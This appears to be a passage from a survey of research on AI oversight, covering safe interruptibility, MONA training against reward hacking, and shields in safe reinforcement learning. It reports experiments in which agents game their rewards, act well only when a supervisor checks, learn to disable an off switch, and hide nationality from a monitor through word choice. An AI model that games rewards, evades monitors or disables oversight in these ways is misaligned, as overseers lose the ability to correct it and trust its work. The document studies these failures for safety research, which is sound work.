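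Q-learning also assumes that the best action in the next state will be available, whether or not an overseer would allow it. Its estimates have to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which doesn't include P_A, so the solution is the best policy for a world without overrides. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same solution because it draws the next action from the policy as though nobody could change it. Orseau and Armstrong had already proposed essentially the same algorithm, called Safe Sarsa, as a repair for ordinary Sarsa.

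Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action actually taken, so it gives a low value to states where people often overrule the agent, and the agent learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong give a small example with γ = 0.5. An agent can earn 0.9 at every step, for a return of 1.8, or take a route that earns 1 at every step, for a return of 2 if it is never interrupted. But at one point on the second route, people can try to stop the agent, and it earns nothing for that step if they succeed. If they succeed at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to take the 0.9 and is not interrupted again.

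Earlier researchers suspected that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following or, like Q-learning, can learn about a different one. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns about the policy it is following but still ignores overrides.

These guarantees require the system to keep carrying out every action in every state, without limit, which fits badly with safety. If an overseer always blocks an action, the algorithm's estimate of that action's value never moves from where it started. Orseau and Armstrong address this by letting interruptions fail some of the time, at a rate that falls towards zero during training. That may be tolerable for a robot that gets wet, but not for an agent that might delete a company's only copies of its contracts. Langlois and Everitt also constructed a case in which empirical Sarsa has no stable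 solution.

### What the algorithms learned in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in an environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to perform a task in simulation or for real, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for honest completion is 0 in simulation and 2 for real, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in simulation and 3 for real. Whenever the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort the real task, which gives a reward of −3.

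They trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of the same algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the last column follow from the rules of the environment:

| Policy | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour for real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, forced to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, forced to abort | 0.6 |
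| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Completes honestly | Completes honestly | 1.8 |

Q-learning does so badly because it attributes the −3 to aborting. On the rare occasions when exploiting the real task goes through, the reward is 3, so the estimate for choosing the real task rises to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. All three value-based algorithms began with the honest policy because of how the program broke ties, then learned policies that earned less reward.

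Evolution strategies needed far more training but found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave well when the supervisor was checking and exploit the flaw in the reward when doing so increased the reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents may be preferable because they leave the flaw easy to see. A supervisor who keeps stopping the same attempt can report it to the developers, who can then fix the reward.

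The other two tests use small grid worlds in which the agent has to reach a goal. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on the way, leaving it stuck for the rest of the attempt, unless the agent first presses a button that disables its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not learn to press the button, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did. Some virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to the fixed learning rate in this test.

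In the second, a bottle of whisky stands on the shortest path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it.

### The cost of ignoring overrides

No algorithm behaved well in both grid worlds, because the whisky overrides the agent's actions just as an overseer does, but represents damage to the agent's own abilities. An algorithm that ignores a veto will also ignore a robot arm that no longer moves as instructed, and won't learn to avoid whatever broke the arm.

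Langlois and Everitt point out that a developer can sometimes handle both cases correctly by choosing which action to record for training. When the developer records the action the agent chose before the whisky scrambled it, a Q-learning agent treats the scrambling as part of its environment and learns to avoid the bottle. The agent ignores an overseer if the developer records the action the overseer substituted. This method works only if the override depends on what the policy would do in the current state, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who simulates the agent somewhere else.

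A routine logging decision can affect what the agent learns from a veto. If a developer records the vetoed proposal with the poor result of the fallback, the agent will learn that such proposals go badly, much as it would from an explicit penalty for refused actions.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to *policy-gradient* methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to high rewards and are common in training language models. Langlois and Everitt tested one of these, REINFORCE, on a separate problem with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment tended to carry out the actions that the policy made least likely. The value-based algorithms kept choosing the best action and averaged −0.46, while evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the actions worth 1 and 0 and had the lowest average,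 −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

### Rewarding approval instead of outcomes

An agent that ignores vetoes can still exploit a flawed reward whenever nobody stops it. Another approach is to base the reward on the overseer's judgement of each action.

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents*. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In effect, the overseer's judgement shapes the proposal before anyone sees it. Christiano expected mistakes to be milder than with an agent that pursues a goal. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, for example, the agent should behave half-heartedly rather than aggressively pursue the wrong thing. However, the agent can't use a brilliant plan that the overseer doesn't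 understand, and it may find actions that the overseer rates highly by mistake.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") and tested it at Google DeepMind. It targets *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, where no single step earns the reward on its own.

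Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus everything that follows. MONA chooses it only for

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only to the extent that the overseer can see the point of each step. Suppose the office agent could rename files today so that the manager would approve deleting them tomorrow. Ordinary training would reward the renaming once the deletion went through. MONA rewards it only if the manager thinks the new names are useful.

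Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a simple causal model of training, that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, this roughly reverses the result for empirical Sarsa, because the agent has a reason to make its current proposal look good but no reason to escape future oversight.

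The proof and part of Langlois and Everitt's analysis both rely on diagrams of causes and effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, 2022) later showed that such diagrams can mislead. In one example, a system recommends content and is rewarded for the clicks it is predicted to get. If the predictions are based on how people responded to past recommendations, the system can adapt to its own influence on people's opinions, even though the diagram shows no incentive to do so. An overseer model trained on past approvals could raise the same problem. The Q-learning result is less exposed because it also has a direct proof.

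### How MONA performed

Two of the three experiments used agents built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the first, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward when it passed those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but easy tests, so its measured reward was high even though its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. This pattern held across ten runs of each method. However, the starting point was artificial, because the researchers had instructed the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

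In the second experiment, an agent rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Both ordinary training and MONA kept the penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. But the ordinarily trained agent had learned to convey nationality through its choice of words. It scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, and its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed the nationality on an otherwise identical application. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without the nationality, and changing it made little difference.

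The monitor's penalty may not have taught the agent to hide the information. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the penalty by accident, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the agent still encoded it covertly. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

The third experiment was a grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera detects the box and ends the attempt. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original team's data for agents with a small neural network. With ordinary training, the agents hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, they hacked 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

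Those MONA agents received approval from a perfect overseer. Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run showed no hacking, but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent had barely learned the task and had little chance to learn the hack.

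Farquhar and colleagues recommend that overseers judge a plan by whether it seems good in advance, without looking at its results. In the loan task, they tried basing approval on results. A fixed copy of a model finished the task, and the agent's first step earned approval according to how well the final decision scored. The hacking came back, because the agent learned to influence the fixed model through the tone of its summary.

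MONA can keep a system from learning good actions that its overseer would not approve. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later admired it. A system trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it because no overseer would have approved it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test answers. They suggest making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

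### Interrupting language-model agents

MONA's two Gemini experiments are the closest evidence here on how language models adapt to oversight during training. Other recent studies interrupt models after training, so they measure how well a model handles an interruption, not whether it would learn to avoid one.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on long web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often kept relying on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile their earlier work with the new request. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering can behave unpredictably after an interruption, and sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent will revise the rest of its plan sensibly after a veto,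 even if the agent doesn't resist.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. It also recommends ways to redirect an agent without ending the whole task. An external override protects against an agent that has learned to disable its oversight, whichever algorithm trained it, but doesn't stop an agent from learning to write more persuasive proposals.

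### Implications for the four forms of proposal

None of these experiments compared single proposals with lists or sets, so the rest of this discussion is inference.

How the agent adapts depends most on whether it finds out about the veto. In Langlois and Everitt's model, the overseer replaces one action with another and the algorithm learns from the replacement. But when the office manager refuses a proposal to delete the backups, the agent reads the refusal and suggests something else. If developers train it on that exchange and treat each proposal as the action, the manager's answers become part of the environment. Even Q-learning would then learn which proposals get approved, so it would no longer be indifferent to oversight.

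With a *single proposal*, hiding refusals from the learning algorithm adds to the overseer's workload, because the agent may keep making the same unacceptable proposal, as Q-learning did in Simulation-Oversight. As a compromise, the agent could respond to a refusal within the current task while its training excludes refusals, but the manager would still have to refuse the backups again next month.

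For a *ranked list* or an *offered set*, developers can credit either the action the system carried out or the whole list. Crediting the action teaches the agent what that action is worth, but nothing about the results of options the overseer never picks. Crediting the whole list also teaches the agent which orders and omissions lead the overseer to the action that earns the most reward, which is a direct route to steering.

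A *permitted set* gives the agent the strongest reason to plan for future oversight. The agent gets no reward when the manager grants a broad permission, but the permission helps it avoid vetoes later. Ordinary training over the whole task could therefore teach the agent to seek wider permissions than it needs. MONA would remove that incentive by rewarding a request for permission only for how useful it seems to the manager at the time. But the manager would then have to judge everything the permission allows in a single step, and a rule that covers forty thousand files is probably too broad to evaluate accurately.

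## Automatic overseers: shields that check an action, a ranking or a set

A manager can't evaluate a permission that covers forty thousand files, but a program can check each file if someone can state exactly what it should refuse. Shields, which come from robotics and control engineering, do this kind of checking on actions such as opening a valve or turning a wheel. Engineers have built shields that check a single proposal, a ranked list or a permitted set. No shield closely matches an offered set, because a basic shield can identify safe actions but not the best one.

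### From a safety rule to a set of safe actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a safety rule and a model of the environment. The rule forbids something, either at a single moment ("the tank never overflows") or over a stretch of time ("once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds"). They write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds now, next or always. The model has no probabilities and can be coarse, but it must list everything that could really happen after each action.

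The method then treats the situation as a game. The system picks actions, and the environment picks any outcome that the model allows, including the worst one. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. A program can find it by elimination:

1. Start with all the states that don't break the rule.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining set.
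3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

An action is safe if every outcome that the model allows lies in the winning region. The elimination also removes states in which failure has not yet happened but can no longer be avoided. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the winning region excludes states in which the car is still on the road but moving too fast to stop.

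Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. An agent has to learn to run the tank on as little energy as possible, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

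The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. A level of 94 is harmless in itself, but once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds. In that time up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out. Starting from 93, the tank could reach

93 + 3 × 2 = 99

and the model counts anything above 99 as a possible overflow. The lower limit works the same way. A closed valve stays closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain away, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. The game for this tank has 602 states, and a desktop computer built the shield in less than a second.

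### The same shield in three positions

Suppose a robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west. There is a wall to the north and another robot is coming from the east, so only south and west are safe. The agent's order of preference is north, east, south, west. Alshiekh and colleagues describe three ways to connect an agent to a shield:

| Interface | What passes between them | What the robot does |
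|---|---|---|
| Preemptive shield | The shield gives the agent a permitted set: south or west | Moves south, the agent's choice |
| Post-posed shield, single proposal | The agent proposes north, and the shield substitutes a safe action | Moves south or west, depending on the shield |
| Post-posed shield, ranked list | The agent proposes north, then east, then south, and the shield takes the first safe entry | Moves south |

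In the basic post-posed shield, the substitute is an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance for each state. With a ranked list, the shield uses a substitute only if every entry is unsafe. If the agent had listed only north and east, the robot might have gone west. The shield always has a substitute, because every state in the winning region has at least one safe action.

A ranking of all available actions leads to the same move as a permitted set, because in both cases the robot carries out the agent's favourite safe action. A shorter ranking leaves the agent just as much autonomy as long as it includes a safe action. The interfaces differ more in what they require. A preemptive shield must identify every safe action before each move, and the agent's software must be able to choose only from those actions. Developers can attach a post-posed shield to a finished system that no longer learns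 and has no information about the shield.

### Minimum interference

A shield could achieve safety by forbidding almost everything, but Alshiekh and colleagues prove that theirs interferes as little as possible, given the rule and the model. It blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation. This means that in at least one environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action creates a real chance of breaking the rule whatever the agent does next.

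The guarantee is only as good as the model. A vaguer model allows more possible environments, so the shield has to block more actions. Suppose the engineers knew that at least half a litre always flows out of the tank each second. The level could then rise by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds, so the shield could let the agent open the valve at any level up to 94.5 litres.

### Why the agent can still learn

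In the convergence argument, the shield and the environment together count as one new environment. With a preemptive shield, this is the original Markov decision process with the unsafe actions removed. With a post-posed shield, an unsafe proposal has the same effect as the action the shield substitutes for it. Either way, the combination is still a Markov decision process, so any algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in such processes will also find it here.

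The argument has two conditions. The agent needs access to the shield's internal state, such as how long ago the valve last moved, because the shield's decisions depend on it. And if a list contains no safe action, the shield has to pick its substitute with fixed probabilities, because if they changed during training, so would the environment the agent is learning about. A human overseer is unlikely to meet either condition, since the agent can't see what the overseer remembers, and the overseer's standards may shift over an afternoon.

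The agent converges to the policy that is best *with the shield in place*, whereas the safely interruptible agents of the previous section learn what would be best if nobody interrupted them. The shielded agent may never stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield replaces each one with a harmless action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore warn that a post-posed shield has to stay on after training.

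### What longer lists added in the grid worlds

An agent can learn from a refusal about actions it never carried out. If the agent makes one unsafe proposal, it can update its estimates for both the proposal and the substitute. If it submits a list of three and all are unsafe, it can make four updates from a single step. Developers can either penalize the rejected actions or give them the same reward as the substitute.

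Alshiekh and colleagues tried this in two grid worlds, using Q-learning with a table of values. In a 9 by 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15 by 9 grid, it had to visit two regions while avoiding another agent that circled the centre. Building the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second.

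Only the unshielded robots broke the rules. In the smaller grid, a shielded robot that submitted lists of three, with penalties for rejected actions, learned faster than an unshielded one, and both reached the maximum reward. An unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions did not reach it. In the larger grid, only the robot that submitted lists of three without penalties found the best path. Robots that made single proposals or received penalties settled on worse routes.

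This is direct evidence that a ranked list can beat a single proposal, but it comes from one small grid and one simple algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues' other tests mainly compare shielded agents with unshielded ones. A simulated car controlled by a neural network learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield enforced its rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing the agent's performance. In the water tank, both kinds of agent found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

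### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 47 papers on methods that guarantee safety both during training and afterwards. They sort the methods by how they change the agent's actions:

- *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses, as a preemptive shield does.
- *Replacement* swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action, either a random one or one supplied by a backup controller. Alshiekh and colleagues' ranked lists belong here.
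- *Projection* swaps an unsafe proposal for the safe action closest to it.

Projection needs a way to measure the distance between actions. If the office agent proposes clearing 220 GB of cache and the rule allows only 150 GB a night, projection clears 150 GB. But if the agent proposes deleting the backups, neither moving the footage nor compressing the project folders is clearly the closer alternative.

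The correction also affects what the agent tries during training. Suppose again that the agent's policy gives deleting the backups a probability of 70%, clearing the cache 20%, and moving the footage and compressing the folders 5% each. If a shield blocks the deletion, the system carries out the other actions with these probabilities:

| Correction | Clear cache | Move footage | Compress folders |
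|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Random replacement | 43% | 28% | 28% |
| Backup controller that always clears the cache | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Masking preserves the agent's relative preferences among the safe actions. Random replacement makes the agent explore more, because the blocked 70% spreads evenly over the alternatives. A backup controller concentrates experience on one action. Projection has a similar effect when actions are continuous, because it moves every blocked proposal to the edge of the safe range.

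The methods also differ in how much computing they require of the overseer. When the actions are separate options, masking has to check each one, so the computation grows in proportion to their number. Replacement with a backup controller needs one check and one action already known to be safe, however many options there are. This makes it the only feasible method in some complex situations where time is short.

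### Four ways to record a refusal

A *learning tuple* is the record of one step from which an algorithm learns. It contains the situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. If the shield changed the action, developers have to decide which action and which reward to record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. Suppose the agent proposes deleting the backups, the shield clears the cache instead, and clearing the cache earns +1. With a penalty of 2 for unsafe proposals, the records are:

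| Learning tuple | What the algorithm records |
|---|---|
| Naive | Deleting the backups earned +1 |
| Adaption penalty | Deleting the backups earned −1 |
| Safe action | Clearing the cache earned +1 |
| Both | Deleting the backups earned −1, and clearing the cache earned +1 |

The naive tuple gives the agent no reason to stop proposing the deletion, because the proposal earns whatever the substitute earns. The penalty gives it a reason to stop. The safe-action tuple correctly records what happened but leaves out the refused proposal. Recording the substituted action also lets developers make a Q-learning agent ignore its overseer, as the previous section described.

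*On-policy* algorithms assume that the actions in their training data came from the agent's current policy, but a substituted action did not. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expected the safe-action tuple to suit *off-policy* algorithms better, since these can learn from actions chosen in other ways.

### The pendulum and quadrotor tests

They compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a quadrotor drone steady in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. They used five common learning algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one choosing from a continuous range of actions and the other from a fixed list. They trained each combination ten times.

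All the shielded agents stayed safe, as the theory requires. The pendulum task was too easy to show clear differences between the methods. With TD3, for example, every variant, including the one with no shield, earned an average reward between −0.07 and −0.09.

The quadrotor was harder. The table shows the average rewards of agents trained with three of the algorithms, where values closer to zero are better. The columns for replacement, projection and masking use the naive tuple, and replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one.

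| Algorithm | No shield | Replacement | Projection | Masking | Replacement with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.28 |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.21 |

Without a shield, the agents trained with TD3 and continuous PPO did badly at the task and had safety violation rates of about 95%. The unshielded agent that chose from a fixed list of actions did well and had no violations in these final tests. A shield can make training succeed where it would otherwise fail, but it isn't always necessary for a good result.

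Replacement earned the highest reward on average over the five algorithms, but masking did better with TD3 and projection did better with continuous PPO. Rewards also varied between episodes, with standard deviations of up to 0.16 for the agents in the table, so the smaller differences mean little.

Krasowski and colleagues' experience helps explain why projection did worse. Projection puts the action on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions for the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the drone has very little room to manoeuvre. Small numerical errors can also leave the program without a solution. A random safe replacement will usually land further from the edge. With SAC, the program had to correct 52% of the agent's actions under projection and only 5% under replacement.

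Masking had a different handicap, because no method existed for masking continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues devised a simple one that treats the safe actions as a box centred on the middle of the full range. When the real safe set has another shape, the box leaves out many safe actions. This handicap reflects the difficulty of describing a permitted set more than a weakness of permitted sets in general.

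### When penalties for refusals help

The adaption penalty led to the highest average reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. For continuous PPO with replacement, it cut the share of corrected actions from 23% to 10%. This is probably because the agent learns which proposals the shield refuses and how to make better ones. But with TD3, the penalty slightly lowered the reward and left the number of corrections about the same.

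Recording only the safe action worked badly when the shield replaced unsafe actions and the agent learned with PPO. The shield had to replace the trained agents' actions on 86% of steps when actions were continuous and 82% when they came from a fixed list. With TD3, an off-policy algorithm, it replaced 7%. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results to the substituted actions, which violate PPO's assumption that its training data comes from its own current policy.

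These results seem to conflict with those from the larger grid world, where penalties led to worse routes. This may be partly because Alshiekh and colleagues' agents learned from the substituted action as well as the penalty. This is the "both" tuple, which on average did worse than the penalty alone in Krasowski and colleagues' tests with replacement. But the tasks and algorithms also differed greatly, so the best way to record a refusal probably has to be found by testing.

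Penalizing an agent for refused actions is less risky with a shield than with a human overseer, because a more attractive description can't get an action past a formal check. The agent could still learn to exploit a mistake in the rule or the model, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may fail because of reward hacking.

### Training under the shield or adding it later

Developers may prefer to train an agent normally and add the shield just before release. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, tested how much this reduces the agent's performance. Hybrid systems mostly change smoothly but sometimes jump, as when a bouncing ball hits the ground and reverses direction.

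Calculating everything that could happen in such a system is often impractical. Brorholt and colleagues instead divided the possible states into small cells and simulated each action from a few points in every cell. For the bouncing ball, this produced a shield in 19 minutes, compared with 41 hours for a method that covers every outcome. The faster method can't guarantee safety, because the simulations may miss some outcomes, so they tested the shields with an agent that acted at random. In a cruise control task, where a car follows another as closely as possible without crashing, they found no violations and concluded with 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe.

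On the same task, an agent that chose from the shield's permitted set throughout training had an average cost of 6,912, while one that trained without the shield and received it afterwards had a cost of 11,371. Agents trained under the shield also did better in the other tasks. An agent that trains alone may come to rely on moves that the shield later blocks, which disrupts its strategy.

Choosing the substitute more carefully recovered little of the loss:

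| Cruise control agent | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Trained under the shield | 6,912 |
| Shielded afterwards, substitute chosen to minimise cost | 10,768 |
| Shielded afterwards, random safe substitute | 11,371 |
| Shielded afterwards, agent's preferred safe action | 11,493 |

The last row is in effect a complete ranked list, because the shield carries out whichever safe action the agent values most. It did slightly worse than a random choice. The agent had learned its preferences without a shield, so its second and third choices weren't much use once the shield had refused the first. In the grid worlds, the agents learned their rankings with the shield active.

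The better agent in this comparison differed in two ways, since it both trained under the shield and chose from a permitted set. Training under the shield probably matters more, because all of Krasowski and colleagues' protected agents trained under protection, and masking gave them no general advantage over replacement.

Brorholt and colleagues also tried training without any shield and penalising violations. Larger penalties made the agents safer but didn't guarantee safety.

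### Choosing a substitute by looking ahead

Random substitutes and fixed backup actions are chosen without considering the task. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) looks for a substitute that also helps the agent reach its goal. It first checks whether the agent's planned moves are safe for a certain number of steps ahead. If they aren't, it makes a temporary copy of the agent's action values and updates the copy by simulating nearby moves with the shield switched on. The agent uses the updated copy to pick a move, and the shield checks that move before the robot carries it out. The process starts over at the next step.

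Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid and then put new obstacles across its usual route. Without a shield, the agent crashed. With a shield that could only stop it, it got stuck in front of the obstacles. With a predictive shield limited to the current step, it went round in a loop. A shield that predicted one step further got the agent to its goal, by routes that were on average 6% longer than the shortest possible over several starting points. Predicting two steps ahead cut the average excess to 5%, but increased the computing time for each move from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds.

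Stopping worked better in a second test, where a closed gate opened at the third time step. The agent with the stop-only shield waited and then took the shortest route, while the agent with the predictive shield took routes about 6% longer. Jin and colleagues point out that going round would have been quicker if the gate had stayed shut until the seventh step or later.

Moving obstacles are much harder to handle. If an obstacle can move one cell at a time, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in these grids. A shield that must allow for all of them will leave the agent almost nowhere to go.

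### Rules that depend on the past

A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked and in serious trouble if it is moving fast. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, build shields for rules about speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Suppose a car occupies cells *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ at three successive steps. Its latest speed is *s*₃ − *s*₂, and its acceleration is

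(*s*₃ − *s*₂) − (*s*₂ − *s*₁) = *s*₃ − 2*s*₂ + *s*₁

If the rule limits acceleration and braking to 2, a car that has just moved 4 cells will move at least 2 more before it stops. If the wall is closer than that, the car can no longer avoid a crash, even though a parked car would be safe in the same place.

A rule about acceleration involves three positions, but the shield only has to store two, because the proposed move supplies the third. For a rule about jerk, it has to store three. Cano and colleagues prove that, in general, a shield can't work with less memory than this. Similarly, a program can't limit a software agent to 200 GB of deletions per day by checking each request in isolation, because it needs a record of what the agent deleted earlier.

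Shields that remember past positions take more computation, because the number of possible histories multiplies with each extra position remembered. Cano and colleagues save time by solving the simpler rules first. They discard positions from which a crash is unavoidable, then combinations of position and speed that make one unavoidable, and then consider acceleration. On a grid of about 540 by 120 cells, this took 24 seconds on a laptop, while two methods without this step failed to finish within a minute. When the car could move up to 16 cells forward per step instead of 12, and most of the limits on its motion were slightly looser, all three methods ran out of time.

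### Accepting some risk

In some environments, no action is perfectly safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software for building shields that permit an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold set by the user, such as 5%. The risk is the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky ones. It can't refuse them all, because standing still is also an action and may be the most dangerous one available.

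The threshold applies to each decision, not to the whole task. An agent that takes a 5% risk twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.95²⁰). A user who can tolerate a 5% risk overall therefore needs a much lower threshold for each action.

Other methods learn some of the information the shield needs. Krasowski and colleagues describe some that start with a small set of states known to be safe and extend it as the agent gains experience. These give only probabilistic guarantees, so unsafe actions may occasionally get through. Another approach gives the program several candidate models and compares them with what happens. It can guarantee safety as long as at least one candidate is correct throughout.

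### Where the guarantee ends

A shield catches every violation of its rule if the rule and the model are correct, which no human overseer can match, but it misses any harm that the rule leaves out. To protect the client contracts, the office would need a rule such as "never delete the only copy of a document" and a reliable record of where all the copies are. If the rule only forbids deleting files less than 90 days old, the shield will let the agent destroy the contracts. A language model that reviews the agent's actions might catch the problem, but it isn't guaranteed to catch every violation.

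Errors in the model can switch off the protection. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction guarantees safety only in environments that fit the model. If the shield observes something the model rules out, such as a tank filling faster than the inflow allows, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action from then on. Developers who use this construction should add an alarm or a safe shutdown for that case.

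Shields also depend on accurate observations. Krasowski and colleagues note that an autonomous system needs verified sensors as well as a verified shield. Simulations often hide this problem. In Seaquest, for example, the agent saw only the screen, but Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield's inputs from the simulator's internal state.

A shield can also be too cautious. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever. Some designers avoid this by weakening the formal rule, for example by not counting collisions that someone else's behaviour makes unavoidable. The car can then still crash without breaking the rule.

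Most of the evidence comes from small simulations, although a few of the methods that Krasowski and colleagues reviewed have run on physical machines, including a small racing car. Larger problems quickly require too much computation. One standard technique for continuous systems becomes infeasible when the state takes more than four numbers to describe, and their quadrotor needs six.

Pranger and Könighofer report that reinforcement learning researchers have made little use of shields, even though the theory is well developed. They attribute this to a lack of convenient software and to the expertise needed to write a formal model of the environment. Their software addresses the first problem, and it also writes the model automatically for a family of small grid worlds. For an agent with access to a company's files, email and bank account, someone would still have to work out what the model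 should contain.

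## Training with people who block, correct or choose

Nobody at the office can list every file that matters, but the manager can usually tell whether a particular deletion is a bad idea. Developers can train a system on people's judgments of individual cases like this when nobody can write down the rule.

### How much an answer can teach

A yes or no carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among four actions carries up to 2 if the manager must pick one. Ranking all four carries up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. If the manager takes the first acceptable entry from a ranked list of *k*, or rejects them all, the answer carries at most log₂(*k* + 1) bits, so extending the list from four entries to nine raises the limit only from 2.3 to 3.3 bits.

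At a 97% approval rate, which is realistic for AI agents, a yes or no carries far less than 1 bit on average:

−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03 ≈ 0.19 bits

Most of this information comes from the refusals. An expected approval conveys about 0.04 bits and a surprising refusal about 5, so in a hundred answers the three refusals supply about 15 of the 19 bits.

But a refusal doesn't show what the agent should have done instead. Suppose the agent thinks each of its four ways of freeing space is equally likely to be the manager's favourite. If the manager refuses to delete the backups, three candidates remain, and the agent's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1.6. If the manager had named the favourite, it would have fallen to zero. The gap is much wider for a robot arm with a thousand possible movements, because a veto rules out only one of them, while a person who guides the arm by hand demonstrates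 a good one.

### Treating each answer as a choice

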